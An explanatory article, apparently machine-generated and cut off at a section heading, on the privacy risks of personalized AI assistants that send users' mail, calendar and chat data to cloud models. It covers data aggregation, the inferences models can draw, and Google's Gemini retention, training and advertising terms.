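# Personal data sent to cloud language models for personalization: the privacy risks, and what on-device processing changes

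## How an assistant uses calendars, email and chats to personalize an answer

A personalized AI assistant uses its user's own records, such as calendar entries, emails, chats, photos and files, to answer questions and carry out tasks. It relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces a reply to the text it receives. The model's training does not cover a particular user's week, so other software has to find the relevant records and supply them with each question. Most such models run in the cloud, on a company's servers, so that company can receive records that were previously kept in separate apps. Some models run on the user's own phone or computer, and many products use both kinds.

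In late 2026, at least three major consumer assistants work this way. Apple began rolling out Siri AI on September 14 (Apple, 2026). Google says Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature works with Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube. OpenAI's ChatGPT can search Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive once a user connects them.

### Ana's dinner

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to arrange dinner with two friends. Her calendar shows repeated visits to a clinic, her email contains a pharmacy receipt, and she recently turned down wine in a group chat with the same friends.

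One company hosts Ana's mail and another hosts her calendar. Both are app hosts, companies whose servers already store an app's data. Her chats are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the devices of the people in the conversation hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them. Another company, the model provider, runs the language model that answers her.

### From the request to the answer

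The assistant first needs access to the records. Ana's mail and calendar are stored on her phone and on the servers of the two app hosts, and the assistant can use either copy. Software on the phone can read the local copy if the operating system permits it. A cloud assistant usually reads the app host's copy through a connector, a link Ana authorizes that lets the assistant read another service's data. OpenAI restricts ChatGPT to content that the connected account can open. Some connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software.

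A connector to the chat company's servers would return only scrambled text. Readable copies of Ana's chats are on her devices and her friends' devices, so the assistant needs access to one of those. Such access is becoming common. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that many AI agents (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks) need complete access to a device, which can include an end-to-end encrypted chat app.

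Ana's mailbox is too large to give to the model whole, so the software searches it. It can send a query to the mail company when she asks her question, or it can search an index built beforehand. OpenAI offers organizations both methods. With "sync" on, ChatGPT indexes a source in advance, and with sync off, it makes a one-time request. An ordinary personal connection to a Google app does not automatically create an index. The index can also stay on the phone, where Apple (2026) keeps the one Siri AI searches.

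Keyword search would miss a good deal. A query about "food and drink preferences" has no word in common with "no wine for me". Many assistants therefore search by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a model computes from a piece of text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *e(q)* is the embedding of the query and *e(t)* the embedding of a stored message, the software commonly ranks messages by the cosine of the angle between the two:

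$$\text{similarity}(q,t) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(t)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(t)\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and it drops as they diverge. Engineers call this dense retrieval, and *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) names it among the techniques behind Google's feature. Either a phone or a server can compute and store the embeddings. Whoever holds the index has derived data (data computed from personal data) about every message in it, including messages that are never retrieved for a request.

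The assistant adds the search results to the context, which is the text that the model receives with a request. Choosing items from several apps and placing them together in one context is called context assembly. Gemini 3, the model that Google used when it launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026, accepts up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos often exceed this limit by orders of magnitude. Google calls selecting and condensing them "context packing".

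For Ana's dinner, the context might include two weeks of her calendar so that the assistant can find a free evening, and those weeks also show her clinic visits. A search of her receipts for restaurants she has liked may also return one from the pharmacy. Her message about wine is directly relevant to where to eat. Two companies and a phone held these items separately, but the context combines them in one piece of text. The phone or a server can assemble the context, but even if the phone does it, it may then send the text to a cloud model.

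In practice the steps repeat, because current models start searches of their own. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip, then past restaurant reservations to infer the user's tastes. It may also draw on photos, earlier Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history. The model has to receive a search result before it can determine whether the result is useful, so a cloud model can receive records that are not reflected in the answer.

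The next step is processing, which means running the model on the context. A phone can do this if the model is small enough, but bigger models need servers. Apple limits its most powerful on-device model to recent hardware, and on iPads and Macs to machines with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Many assistants use a local model where they can and pass harder requests to a cloud model, which is called fallback. Apple may send those requests to private cloud processing, on servers designed to stop even their operator from reading them. Users often cannot tell where a request was processed. EFF suggests a crude test, which is to turn off the internet connection and try the feature again. If it still works, it probably runs on the device.

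The model's output may be an answer or an action. In June 2026, Apple demonstrated something close to Ana's request. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes how a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's message history, drafted an invitation with a menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. A phone can draft an invitation without a server, but it still has to send the invitation to the friends and any booking to the restaurant. Assistants often act through other apps. Google's Gemini, for example, can create calendar events and, on Android devices, send messages through WhatsApp.

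Finally, the assistant may save facts or summaries about the user that persist between sessions, known as assistant memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as a set of short statements, *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}. When the user asks a new question *q*, the assistant joins the statements and the question into one text, [*M* ‖ *q*], and the model responds to it. ChatGPT may extract new statements after each turn of a conversation, and Anthropic's Claude may do so at the end of a session.

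In the simplest design, which Pulipaka and colleagues believe many deployed assistants use, the assistant sends the full set of statements to the model with every question. If it stored "Ana does not drink wine" after the dinner, the model will receive that line again when she asks about her taxes, whether or not it affects the reply. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases in which memories from one part of life could intrude on a question about another, and measured a median failure rate of 53%. They had searched for combinations likely to cause failures, so the everyday rate is probably much lower.

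An assistant's memory can be stored on the device or on a server, and it can remain after the user disconnects the app that supplied it. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete saved memories or existing chats. A remark from Ana's encrypted chat could therefore remain in her assistant's memory as a plain sentence, where the chat app's encryption no longer protects it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a memory from an inference. A note that Ana turned down wine is a memory because she said so explicitly, while a conclusion about her reason would be an inference because she never gave one.

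### Who might learn something

Seven parties could learn something about Ana along the way.

| Party | In Ana's case | Possible source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that runs the language model | Contexts that reach its servers, and any memory it stores |
| App hosts | Her mail, calendar and chat companies | Records they already store; for chats, only the encrypted form |
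| Device maker | The company behind her phone and its operating system | Data that the system sends to the maker's servers |
| Other apps | A restaurant booking service, for instance | Details that the assistant passes on |
| People with access to the device | A partner, a repairer, a thief with the passcode | The screen, the apps, the assistant's history |
| Outsiders | Hackers, or senders of booby-trapped emails | A data breach, or an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions |
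| The state | Police, courts, government agencies | Legal demands to companies, or the phone itself |

One company may play several of these roles. Google makes Pixel phones, hosts Gmail and runs Gemini, so a Gmail user who asks Gemini about an email sends it to a company that already had it. Ana's model provider hosts neither her mail nor her calendar, so her request can give it records it never held. Data can also flow from the assistant to a connected app. When ChatGPT uses such an app, OpenAI may share relevant parts of the conversation with it, along with relevant memories if the settings permit. EFF points out that police can often obtain stored chats with a subpoena or a search warrant, and that transcripts have already appeared in court cases.

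Security researchers often start by assuming that a model provider like Ana's is honest-but-curious, meaning that it runs the service correctly but may store and study everything it receives. It does not tamper with the software or break into Ana's phone. This assumption is useful because it separates what a provider is able to learn from what it has promised not to look at, and a promise can change with a new owner, a new policy or a court order. The assumption is too mild for some purposes, since it leaves out providers that cheat and hackers who get into honest ones.

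Users care a good deal about who uses the information a model infers about them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. The participants were generally comfortable with the platform using these inferences, but markedly less comfortable with advertisers or third-party apps doing so. The sample is small and includes only regular users, so it is weak evidence of how the wider public feels. But the information was the same in each case and only the recipient and the use differed, so the difference in comfort is hard to explain if privacy just means secrecy.

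### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that privacy holds when information flows by the norms of the social setting it came from, such as health care or friendship. ("Context" here means that setting, not the text that a model receives.) The theory originally addressed surveillance in public places, where cameras and shopper cards record things that anyone nearby could have seen. Under this theory, a patient loses no privacy by describing symptoms to a doctor, but does if the doctor passes them to an employer.

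Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, specifies five parameters for comparing information flows: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information travels. Leaving out any of them makes the description ambiguous. The comparison below covers Ana's pharmacy receipt when it is first sent and when a cloud assistant later retrieves it.

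| Parameter | The pharmacy emails the receipt | The assistant plans the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | The pharmacy | The assistant, at Ana's request |
| Recipient | Ana, as a customer | The model provider |
| Type of information | A purchase of medicine | The same purchase |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, as proof of a sale | With the permission Ana gave when she connected her mail |

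The sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed, which Nissenbaum considers a violation at first sight. But a new flow of information may be better than the old custom, so the evaluation then considers the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the setting. Health care depends on patients speaking frankly, and patients who fear where their information will end up may lie to their doctors or stay away. Sharing the receipt is hard to justify given that risk, since it doesn't help anyone choose a restaurant, while the message about wine is easier to justify because it helps the friends pick a place Ana will enjoy.

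Nissenbaum counts consent as one of many possible terms of transmission, and denies that notice and consent are enough to make a flow appropriate. On her theory, then, a flow can be inappropriate even if Ana agreed to it when she connected her mail. Readers who think people should be free to make bad bargains with their own data will not be persuaded. Another difficulty is that Nissenbaum presumes established norms are sound unless there is reason to think otherwise. She concedes that critics may call this naive, because powerful people do much to establish the norms. An assistant that reads mail, calendar and chats together also has no close precedent, though a private secretary is perhaps the nearest. Nissenbaum now accepts that in such cases one can set out the five values and judge the flow directly, without comparing it to an older practice.

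The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who helped to formalize the theory, has pressed for adding use as a sixth parameter. The model provider might use Ana's receipt once to answer her and then delete it, or it might keep the receipt to train a model or select advertisements. Every entry in the table could be the same in both cases. In 2019, Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need this addition.

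## Why combined data reveal more than the same data kept apart

Aggregation means combining separate pieces of information about a person, as Ana's assistant does with her clinic visits, pharmacy receipt and message about wine. None of the three mentions pregnancy, and Ana may not be pregnant, but someone who reads them together could easily suspect that she is.

*Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) restates a taxonomy of privacy that Solove, an American legal scholar, first published in 2006. It sorts sixteen problems into four groups: information collection, processing, dissemination, and invasions. Aggregation, the combining of data about a person, is a processing problem, so it can occur without anyone collecting a new fact or passing one on. The original definition, which Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes, emphasizes that combined data can reveal facts a person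 did not expect anyone to learn when she gave up the separate pieces.

Disclosure, by contrast, means revealing true information about someone to others, even a single fact. For example, a receptionist might tell Ana's employer about her clinic visits. Re-identification means attaching a name to data that had none, such as working out which patient an anonymous hospital record describes. It hardly arises for Ana because she uses her assistant under her own name.

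An inference, such as "Ana is pregnant", goes beyond what any single item of data states. Solove's taxonomy doesn't list inference separately, and its definition of aggregation includes the new facts that combined data reveal. For assistants, it helps to distinguish aggregation from inference, because software can aggregate data without anyone drawing a conclusion, and a reader can sometimes infer a lot from one message.

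American courts have often treated information as private only while it stays hidden, which Solove calls the "secrecy paradigm". By that standard, Ana loses no privacy when an assistant combines facts that some company already knew. The Supreme Court took a broader view in a 1989 case about criminal histories. Although the entries were public records, the Court saw "a vast difference" between a computerized summary in one place and files scattered across courthouses and police stations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it extended similar reasoning to records of a phone's location. Anyone nearby can see a person in the street, but a long record of that person's movements reveals "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations".

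The legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo object that the taxonomy has no principled test for what counts as a privacy problem, so it could include almost any harm that involves information. Solove replies that strict definitions do more damage, because courts then dismiss real problems that fall outside them. This dispute affects aggregation less than most of the other problems in the taxonomy, because the effect of combining data can be calculated without settling whether it counts as a privacy problem.

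### Ana's case in numbers

Bayes' rule determines how much a clue should change a belief. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of how often clinic visits or receipts indicate pregnancy.

Suppose that 2% of women like Ana are pregnant at any given time. That is the prior probability, and as odds it is 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among women who are pregnant than among women who are not. Suppose the ratio is 8 for the clinic visits, 6 for the receipt and 5 for turning down wine. If *H* is the hypothesis that Ana is pregnant and *c* is a clue, then

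$$\frac{P(H\mid c)}{P(\neg H\mid c)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(c\mid H)}{P(c\mid \neg H)}$$

The clinic visits alone raise the odds to 8 to 49, a probability of 8/57, or about 14%. The three clues together multiply the odds by 8 × 6 × 5 = 240. The odds are then 240 to 49, and the probability is 240/289, or about 83%.

| Who | Clues they can read | Probability that Ana is pregnant |
|---|---|---|
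| Chat company | None, because of the encryption | 2% |
| Friends in the group chat | The message about wine | 9% |
| Mail company | The receipt | 11% |
| Calendar company | The clinic visits | 14% |
| Anyone who reads the assembled context | All three | 83% |

The calendar company has the best single clue, but if it guessed that Ana was pregnant, it would have only about a 14% chance of being right. Someone who read the context, which contains all three clues, would have about an 83% chance. Any two clues give between 38% and 49%, so adding the third still makes a large difference.

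Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the clues are conditionally independent. Among pregnant women, and separately among the rest, knowing one clue must not change how likely the others are. Without that assumption, the ratio for each new clue has to allow for the clues already counted:

$$\frac{P(c_1,c_2,c_3\mid H)}{P(c_1,c_2,c_3\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(c_1\mid H)}{P(c_1\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(c_2\mid c_1,H)}{P(c_2\mid c_1,\neg H)}\times\frac{P(c_3\mid c_1,c_2,H)}{P(c_3\mid c_1,c_2,\neg H)}$$

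Ana's clues probably do overlap. People who visit a clinic repeatedly, for whatever reason, often come away with a prescription, so the receipt adds little once the visits are known. If the receipt's ratio drops from 6 to 1.5, the combined probability falls from 83% to 55%. The medicine may also be one that doesn't mix with alcohol, which would explain the wine. If the wine's ratio drops to 1.5 as well, the probability falls to 27%. That is still nearly double the probability from the clinic visits alone, but a company that ignored the overlap would greatly overestimate it at 83%.

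Dependence between items can also increase what they reveal together. A booking code in one email and a list of what the codes mean in another may each reveal nothing about Ana's health, but make it clear when combined. Checking each item separately for sensitive content would miss this.

### What language models can work out

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first broad test of whether language models draw such conclusions. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. They then gave each profile's comments to nine models. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one example, GPT-4 inferred from a complaint about waiting at a junction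 for a "hook turn" that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Removing place names and other identifying details with a commercial tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy on location from about 86% to about 55%.

The labels record what human readers could tell from the profiles with the help of forum names and search engines, which the models did not have, so the score measures agreement with careful readers rather than truth. Staab and colleagues did not compare single comments with whole profiles, so their test is better evidence that models can infer personal details than that combining data reveals more. Their most important finding may be their estimate that using the models cost a hundredth as much as using human readers and took 1/240 of the time, which makes it practical to profile people nobody would have paid an investigator to study.

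Newer systems can find the data as well as read it. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a person's name and main affiliation, searches the public web, and uses what it finds to choose its next search. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in 21 minutes for less than three dollars. Human experts took 18 minutes and found about 15 facts, all correct.

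Academics leave an unusually large public trail, so Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 volunteers from varied occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person with 92% accuracy. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city, from a second city at weekends, and about high-end restaurants in both. By combining these posts, the agent inferred the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post. The volunteer confirmed all three.

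Both teams used public posts and pages, but profiling someone from a real inbox would mostly be easier. Chen and colleagues' agent had to find relevant pages and check that they concerned the right person, which would be much less of a problem in someone's own account. Mail also contains appointments, receipts and arguments that few people would publish. The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so today's would probably do better. However, inboxes are also full of forwarded messages and records of presents bought for other people, which can mislead a model. More importantly, the researchers instructed the models to build profiles, while Ana only asks for a dinner. Their results show what an honest-but-curious provider could learn if it used a model to build profiles from the contexts it had kept.

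*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether assistants reveal such conclusions when nobody asks for them. Its benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 synthetic cases. In a typical case, a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, and in another session mentions the code used to book it. Later the user comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the sessions show that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that date. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list. To make sure that each secret depended on combining sessions, the researchers had three models check them. All three had to reject the conclusion when they read any one session, and at least two had to recover it from the full history.

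Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems that each passed up to five stored records to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model instructed not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if the complete secret appeared in at least two of three answers. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, in 22.9% when the model received the whole history, and never when it received no history. With other models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, the rates for retrieved memories ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

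They also cut the links between records in 207 cases by replacing shared names and identifiers with labels that changed from one clause to the next, while leaving the service, place and date readable. The disclosure rate fell from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model received the original sessions as separate items, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with a memory system called MemGPT. The sensitive details were all still there, but there was less to connect them to one person. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of aggregation by itself.

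MemJoin's percentages can't be used to estimate how often a real assistant would reveal a secret, because every case contains one by design and models graded the answers. The percentages also understate what a cloud provider could learn, because they count only secrets that appeared in answers. That count matters most when an answer goes to someone else. A provider that receives the full history has all the clues even if the answer leaves the secret out, and at least two of the three checking models could work out the secret in all 288 cases.

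### What people mind, and what they foresee

The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study were fairly comfortable with what a model had inferred from their chats, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale, and they reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Intrusive inferences averaged 3.2 for comfort when participants found them unsurprising and 1.7 when they found them surprising. One participant said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated, which she had not expected the model to infer from her earlier conversations.

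Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate but judged 23 of those not worth the system having. They found another 22 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job description, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive different kinds of profiling would feel. They rated conclusions assembled from several sources as significantly more invasive than those drawn from one, but they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information was invasive at all. Many people apparently object to the profile without objecting to the steps that produce it, which makes it hard for them to know when to refuse.

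They would also have to anticipate the inference. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults which personal attributes a language model could infer from short texts. Each text allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes. Participants identified the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. In one text, a remark about passengers' respect revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others. Participants also often suspected inferences that the text did not support. Even after learning the answer, they hid it in only 28% of their rewrites.

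The texts were synthetic and described strangers, so participants may have taken less care than they would with their own messages. The test was otherwise easier than real life, because participants knew that each text might reveal something and considered only one at a time. To foresee what her three clues reveal, Ana would have to remember all of them and guess that her assistant would retrieve them together.

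Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that privacy law relies heavily on people controlling their own information, but they can't tell which information needs protection if harmless-looking data can support sensitive predictions. Ana knew that she was letting an assistant read her mail, but she could not have listed what someone could conclude from her mail, calendar and chats together.

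### People who agreed to nothing

Ana's accounts also contain information about other people. Suppose her friend Ben writes in a group chat that he can't come on Thursday because he has therapy. When the assistant reads the chat to find a free evening, Ben's message enters its context. Only Ana gave the assistant access. Ben may have no account with the model provider and may never find out that the assistant read his message. In Nissenbaum's terms, Ben is the subject of this information flow, and he never agreed that Ana's permission would be enough to allow it.

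People in Ben's position have received little attention from researchers. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, analysed 1,322 papers on AI privacy and found that 92% focused on models memorizing their training data or on cryptographic protection for chats. In their classification of privacy incidents, they count bystanders as victims when a malicious user has a model infer personal information about them or search the web for it, but they list only the user as a victim when documents retrieved by an assistant leak. Ben's message would be among those documents, so he should be listed as a victim too.

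When Ben sent Ana a message, he took the risk that she would show it to others, and if he had sent an email instead, her mail company would have it anyway. A large assistant provider may receive his messages from many of its customers, whereas gossip usually carries one remark at a time. If Ana, Ben's sister and one of his colleagues all use the same cloud assistant, the provider could in principle combine what their accounts contain about him, whether or not any provider does this. The arithmetic that took Ana from 2% to 83% would then apply to Ben, even though he has never used the product.

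Ana is exposed in the same way. Even if she chose an assistant that keeps everything on her phone, a friend's cloud assistant could still read her message about wine from the friend's copy of the chat. Chen and colleagues' volunteers had a similar problem with information published online. Three quarters of them found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them felt they had no control over it.

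Some inferences inherently concern two people. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were most protective of inferences about relationships. Their comfort with the chatbot company using these inferences averaged 3.1, compared with 4.2 for inferences about their interests. The researchers asked only the account holders, so the ratings don't measure how their friends, partners and colleagues would feel. When people shared an account, the model could also attribute one person's messages to another.

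### The objection that personalization needs inference

An assistant could hardly personalize anything without drawing conclusions about its user. Ana wants hers to infer that a wine bar is a poor choice, and she would think a friend considerate for noticing the same thing. If inference were harmful in itself, the friend would be harming her too. Monteiro and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Participants tended to be more comfortable with inferences they found more useful (rank correlation 0.61).

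As the objection says, an inference need not be harmful. Whether it is depends on who holds it and what they do with it. Software on Ana's phone could use the suspicion that she is pregnant to rule out the wine bar, then delete the inference. A retailer could use the same inference to send her advertisements for prams, which her family might see before she has told them. An employer could use it to pass her over for promotion. This fits the comfort ratings that Monteiro and colleagues found, which averaged 3.75 for the chatbot company improving conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on a user's behalf. Each question paired one recipient with one use, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the recipient or the use mattered more.

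Personalization also needs less inference than the objection suggests. To choose a restaurant, the assistant needs to know that Ana isn't drinking, but not why. MemJoin's tasks work the same way. When Qwen3.5-9B received the full history, 89% of its successful answers did not state the complete secret. Some requests do depend on a sensitive conclusion, such as a question about which medicines are safe in pregnancy. Even then, a sufficiently capable model on Ana's phone could reach that conclusion without a company receiving the evidence.

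Some harms, however, do not depend on who receives the data or how they use it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting agency had falsely labelled people as terrorists in their files. The Supreme Court ruled that those whose files had not yet been sent to anyone else had suffered no concrete injury and could not sue. Anyone who thinks all harm comes from the recipient and the use would have to agree. Solove, who criticized the ruling with the legal scholar Danielle Citron, argues that the Court overlooked the distress such a label would cause any reasonable person, and the loans and jobs people can lose because of errors in their files. An assistant's false conclusion about Ana could likewise distress her if she discovered it, even if no one else had ever seen it.

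## What it means for a model provider to see the data

Ana's model provider receives text from which a careful reader could suspect that she is pregnant. Whether anyone learns this depends on what the company does with the text. A server may use it for a few seconds and then discard it. The company may also store it, show it to a contractor, train a model on it or hand it to a court. People call all of these "seeing" the data, but they reveal different things to different people, and Ana can undo only some of them.

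| Event | What has to happen | Who then knows what | Can Ana undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing in memory | A server decrypts the context and runs the model on it | The server holds readable text, but no person has to look at it | She has nothing to undo if the server then erases it |
| Logging | Software writes the request, or details such as its time and size, to a disk | Engineers with access to the logs could read what the software wrote | Seldom; logs expire on the company's schedule |
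| Retention | The company keeps the chat or memory with her account | The company can return to it later, as can anyone who gets into her account | Usually, by deleting it, though some copies may last longer |
| Human review | An employee or contractor opens a sample of chats | A stranger knows what the chat contains, perhaps without her name | No |
| Training | The company adds the text to the examples a model learns from | The model may absorb details and could repeat them to other users | She can stop future use but can't change a finished model |
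| Advertising use | Software derives interests from the text and selects ads | The advertising system holds the interests, and people near her screen see the ads | She can stop future use but can't take back ads she has already seen |
| Legal disclosure | A court or agency makes a valid demand | Police, officials or opposing lawyers can read it | No, though she or the company may be able to contest the demand first |
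| Theft or insider access | A hacker breaks in, or an employee misuses access | The intruder knows the content, as does anyone who gets a copy | No |

Only processing is unavoidable in an ordinary cloud service. Encryption protects Ana's request while it crosses the internet, but the server has to decrypt the request because a standard language model can compute only on readable text. The server keeps its intermediate calculations in memory while the model writes the answer. Some providers keep those calculations for minutes or hours so another request with the same opening text costs less. Except in private cloud processing, an honest-but-curious provider could copy the context while it is readable, and Ana could not tell.

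A company saves chats so that users can return to them, and keeps logs so that its engineers can trace faults and abuse. Both store text, and deleting a chat may leave its text in the log until the log expires.

Training does something else to the text. The company adjusts the model's parameters, *θ*, to reduce a quantity that is large when the model finds its training text improbable:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

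Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Each adjustment makes the training text slightly more probable, so a model could in principle complete a line of Ana's receipt for a stranger. This is unlikely for a message that appears once among trillions of tokens, and more likely for text that recurs. Deleting the receipt afterwards does not change *θ*. The reliable way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without her text, which no company is likely to do for one customer.

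Retention matters more than it may seem to, because a company can review, train on, disclose or lose only what it still has.

### Google's terms for connected apps

Google's published terms describe most of these events for one product, Gemini. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, eligible users can connect Gemini to Google Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and Chat), to Search services such as Maps and Flights, and to Contacts, Wallet, Photos and YouTube. Wallet can give Gemini access to payment methods and information from linked bank accounts. Depending on the settings, Google uses Photos to infer the user's interests, relationships and past whereabouts, partly by associating the user's face with locations and times. Google warns that the data may concern race, religion and health, and that Gemini will also have access to whatever the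 user later adds to these apps.

Google states that it does not train its generative models "directly" on the Gmail inbox, on Drive, Calendar or Wallet, or on the images and audio in Google Photos. But if a setting called Keep Activity is on, it does train them on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini draws from those sources to answer a question. Google concedes that when an email or file is brief or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". A pharmacy receipt is usually a few lines long, so all of it could become training text. Many emails stay out of training because Gemini never retrieves them, but those it does retrieve relate to what the user is asking about, such as an illness or a debt.

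Google adds in its terms for Search, which has a similar feature, that it takes steps to reduce personal information before training. How well this protects users depends on what information remains. In Staab and colleagues' test, GPT-4 could often still work out where a writer lived after a commercial tool had removed the identifying details. Google may well have better tools, but it is hard to remove the clues from a summary of someone's travel plans without making the summary useless.

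People also read some of the data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that reviewers, including contractors, check a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but a chat that mentions dinner with Ben and an appointment at a named clinic may still identify its author. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. For Search, it asks them not to connect apps that contain such information, though most inboxes would contain some.

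How long Google keeps a Gemini chat depends on the user's settings and on whether the chat happens to be picked for human review. Suppose that on January 1, 2027, a user with Keep Activity on asks about a clinic appointment. By default, Google deletes the chat after 18 months, in July 2028. The user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit instead, and can delete the chat at any time. But deleting a chat that has already been picked for review does not remove the reviewed copy, which Google may keep for up to three years, until about the start of 2030.

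With Keep Activity off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not use them to train its models, but it may still have people review them to protect its users and the public. If a user rates an answer with the setting off, the feedback sent to Google includes up to the last 24 hours of chats, along with any content from connected apps. Staff may review this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, so giving feedback can remove much of the setting's privacy benefit.

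Disconnecting Gmail stops Gemini from fetching more mail, but it doesn't remove anything already in Gemini's saved activity. Neither does deleting the original email. To withdraw one receipt, a user has to delete both the email and the chat that used it, and even that may not be enough if a reviewer has already selected the chat. The user's friends have even less control. For users under European and British data protection law, Google relies on "legitimate interests", rather than consent, to process what a request contains about other people. That would include Ben's message about therapy.

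Google applies stricter terms to the Gemini features inside Gmail. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google promises not to train generative models on the content and not to store prompts or answers without permission. Google's *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) describes a Gemini that does an isolated task, such as summarizing a long email, and retains nothing. A person who asks Gemini to summarize an email therefore gets different terms depending on whether they ask inside Gmail or outside it. The stricter terms also show that a cloud assistant can work with mail without keeping it or learning from it.

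### The change to Google's advertising promise

When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it scanned messages to choose ads, so someone who wrote about running might see ads for running shoes. AP reported in 2017 that Google would stop this. Google repeated the promise in 2021, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026).

Until October 16, 2026, Google said in its privacy policy, "We don't show you personalized ads based on your content" from Drive, Gmail and Photos (quoted in Ghedin, 2026, *Blink and you missed it*). The version in force since then, still on Google's *Privacy Policy* page, keeps the sentence but adds the exception "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to other parts of Google "that support personalized ads".

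The exception mainly concerns people who have connected Gmail or Photos to Google Search, including AI Mode, its conversational feature. A single connection gives all Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and Hotels, access to the data. In Google's example, a user asks about a recent hotel booking, and Search may take the details from an email and suggest things to do near the hotel. The change does not cover chats in the Gemini app. Google does not use those chats for ads and promises to "clearly communicate" any decision to start.

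*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports Google's explanation that connecting apps is optional and that ads will not draw directly on the inbox or photo library, but will continue to reflect the user's query, the context of the answer and the user's interests. But on its help page for Search, Google says the service may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from those sources to personalize results, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". "Directly" therefore has the same narrow meaning here as in the terms on training. Without reading the inbox itself, an ad system could still use information that another part of Search has extracted from it.

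Google does not give advertisers access to anyone's mail or photos, and its *Frequently asked questions* describes the audience data they receive as aggregated. Google also bars personalized ads based on sensitive categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation. MindLounge points out that this rule restricts how Google uses an inference but does not stop a model from making it. In October, Google was still testing ads in AI Mode for people who have connected their apps. MindLounge reports that Google does not offer Personal Intelligence in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, and Google has not explained why.

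### Terms at other companies

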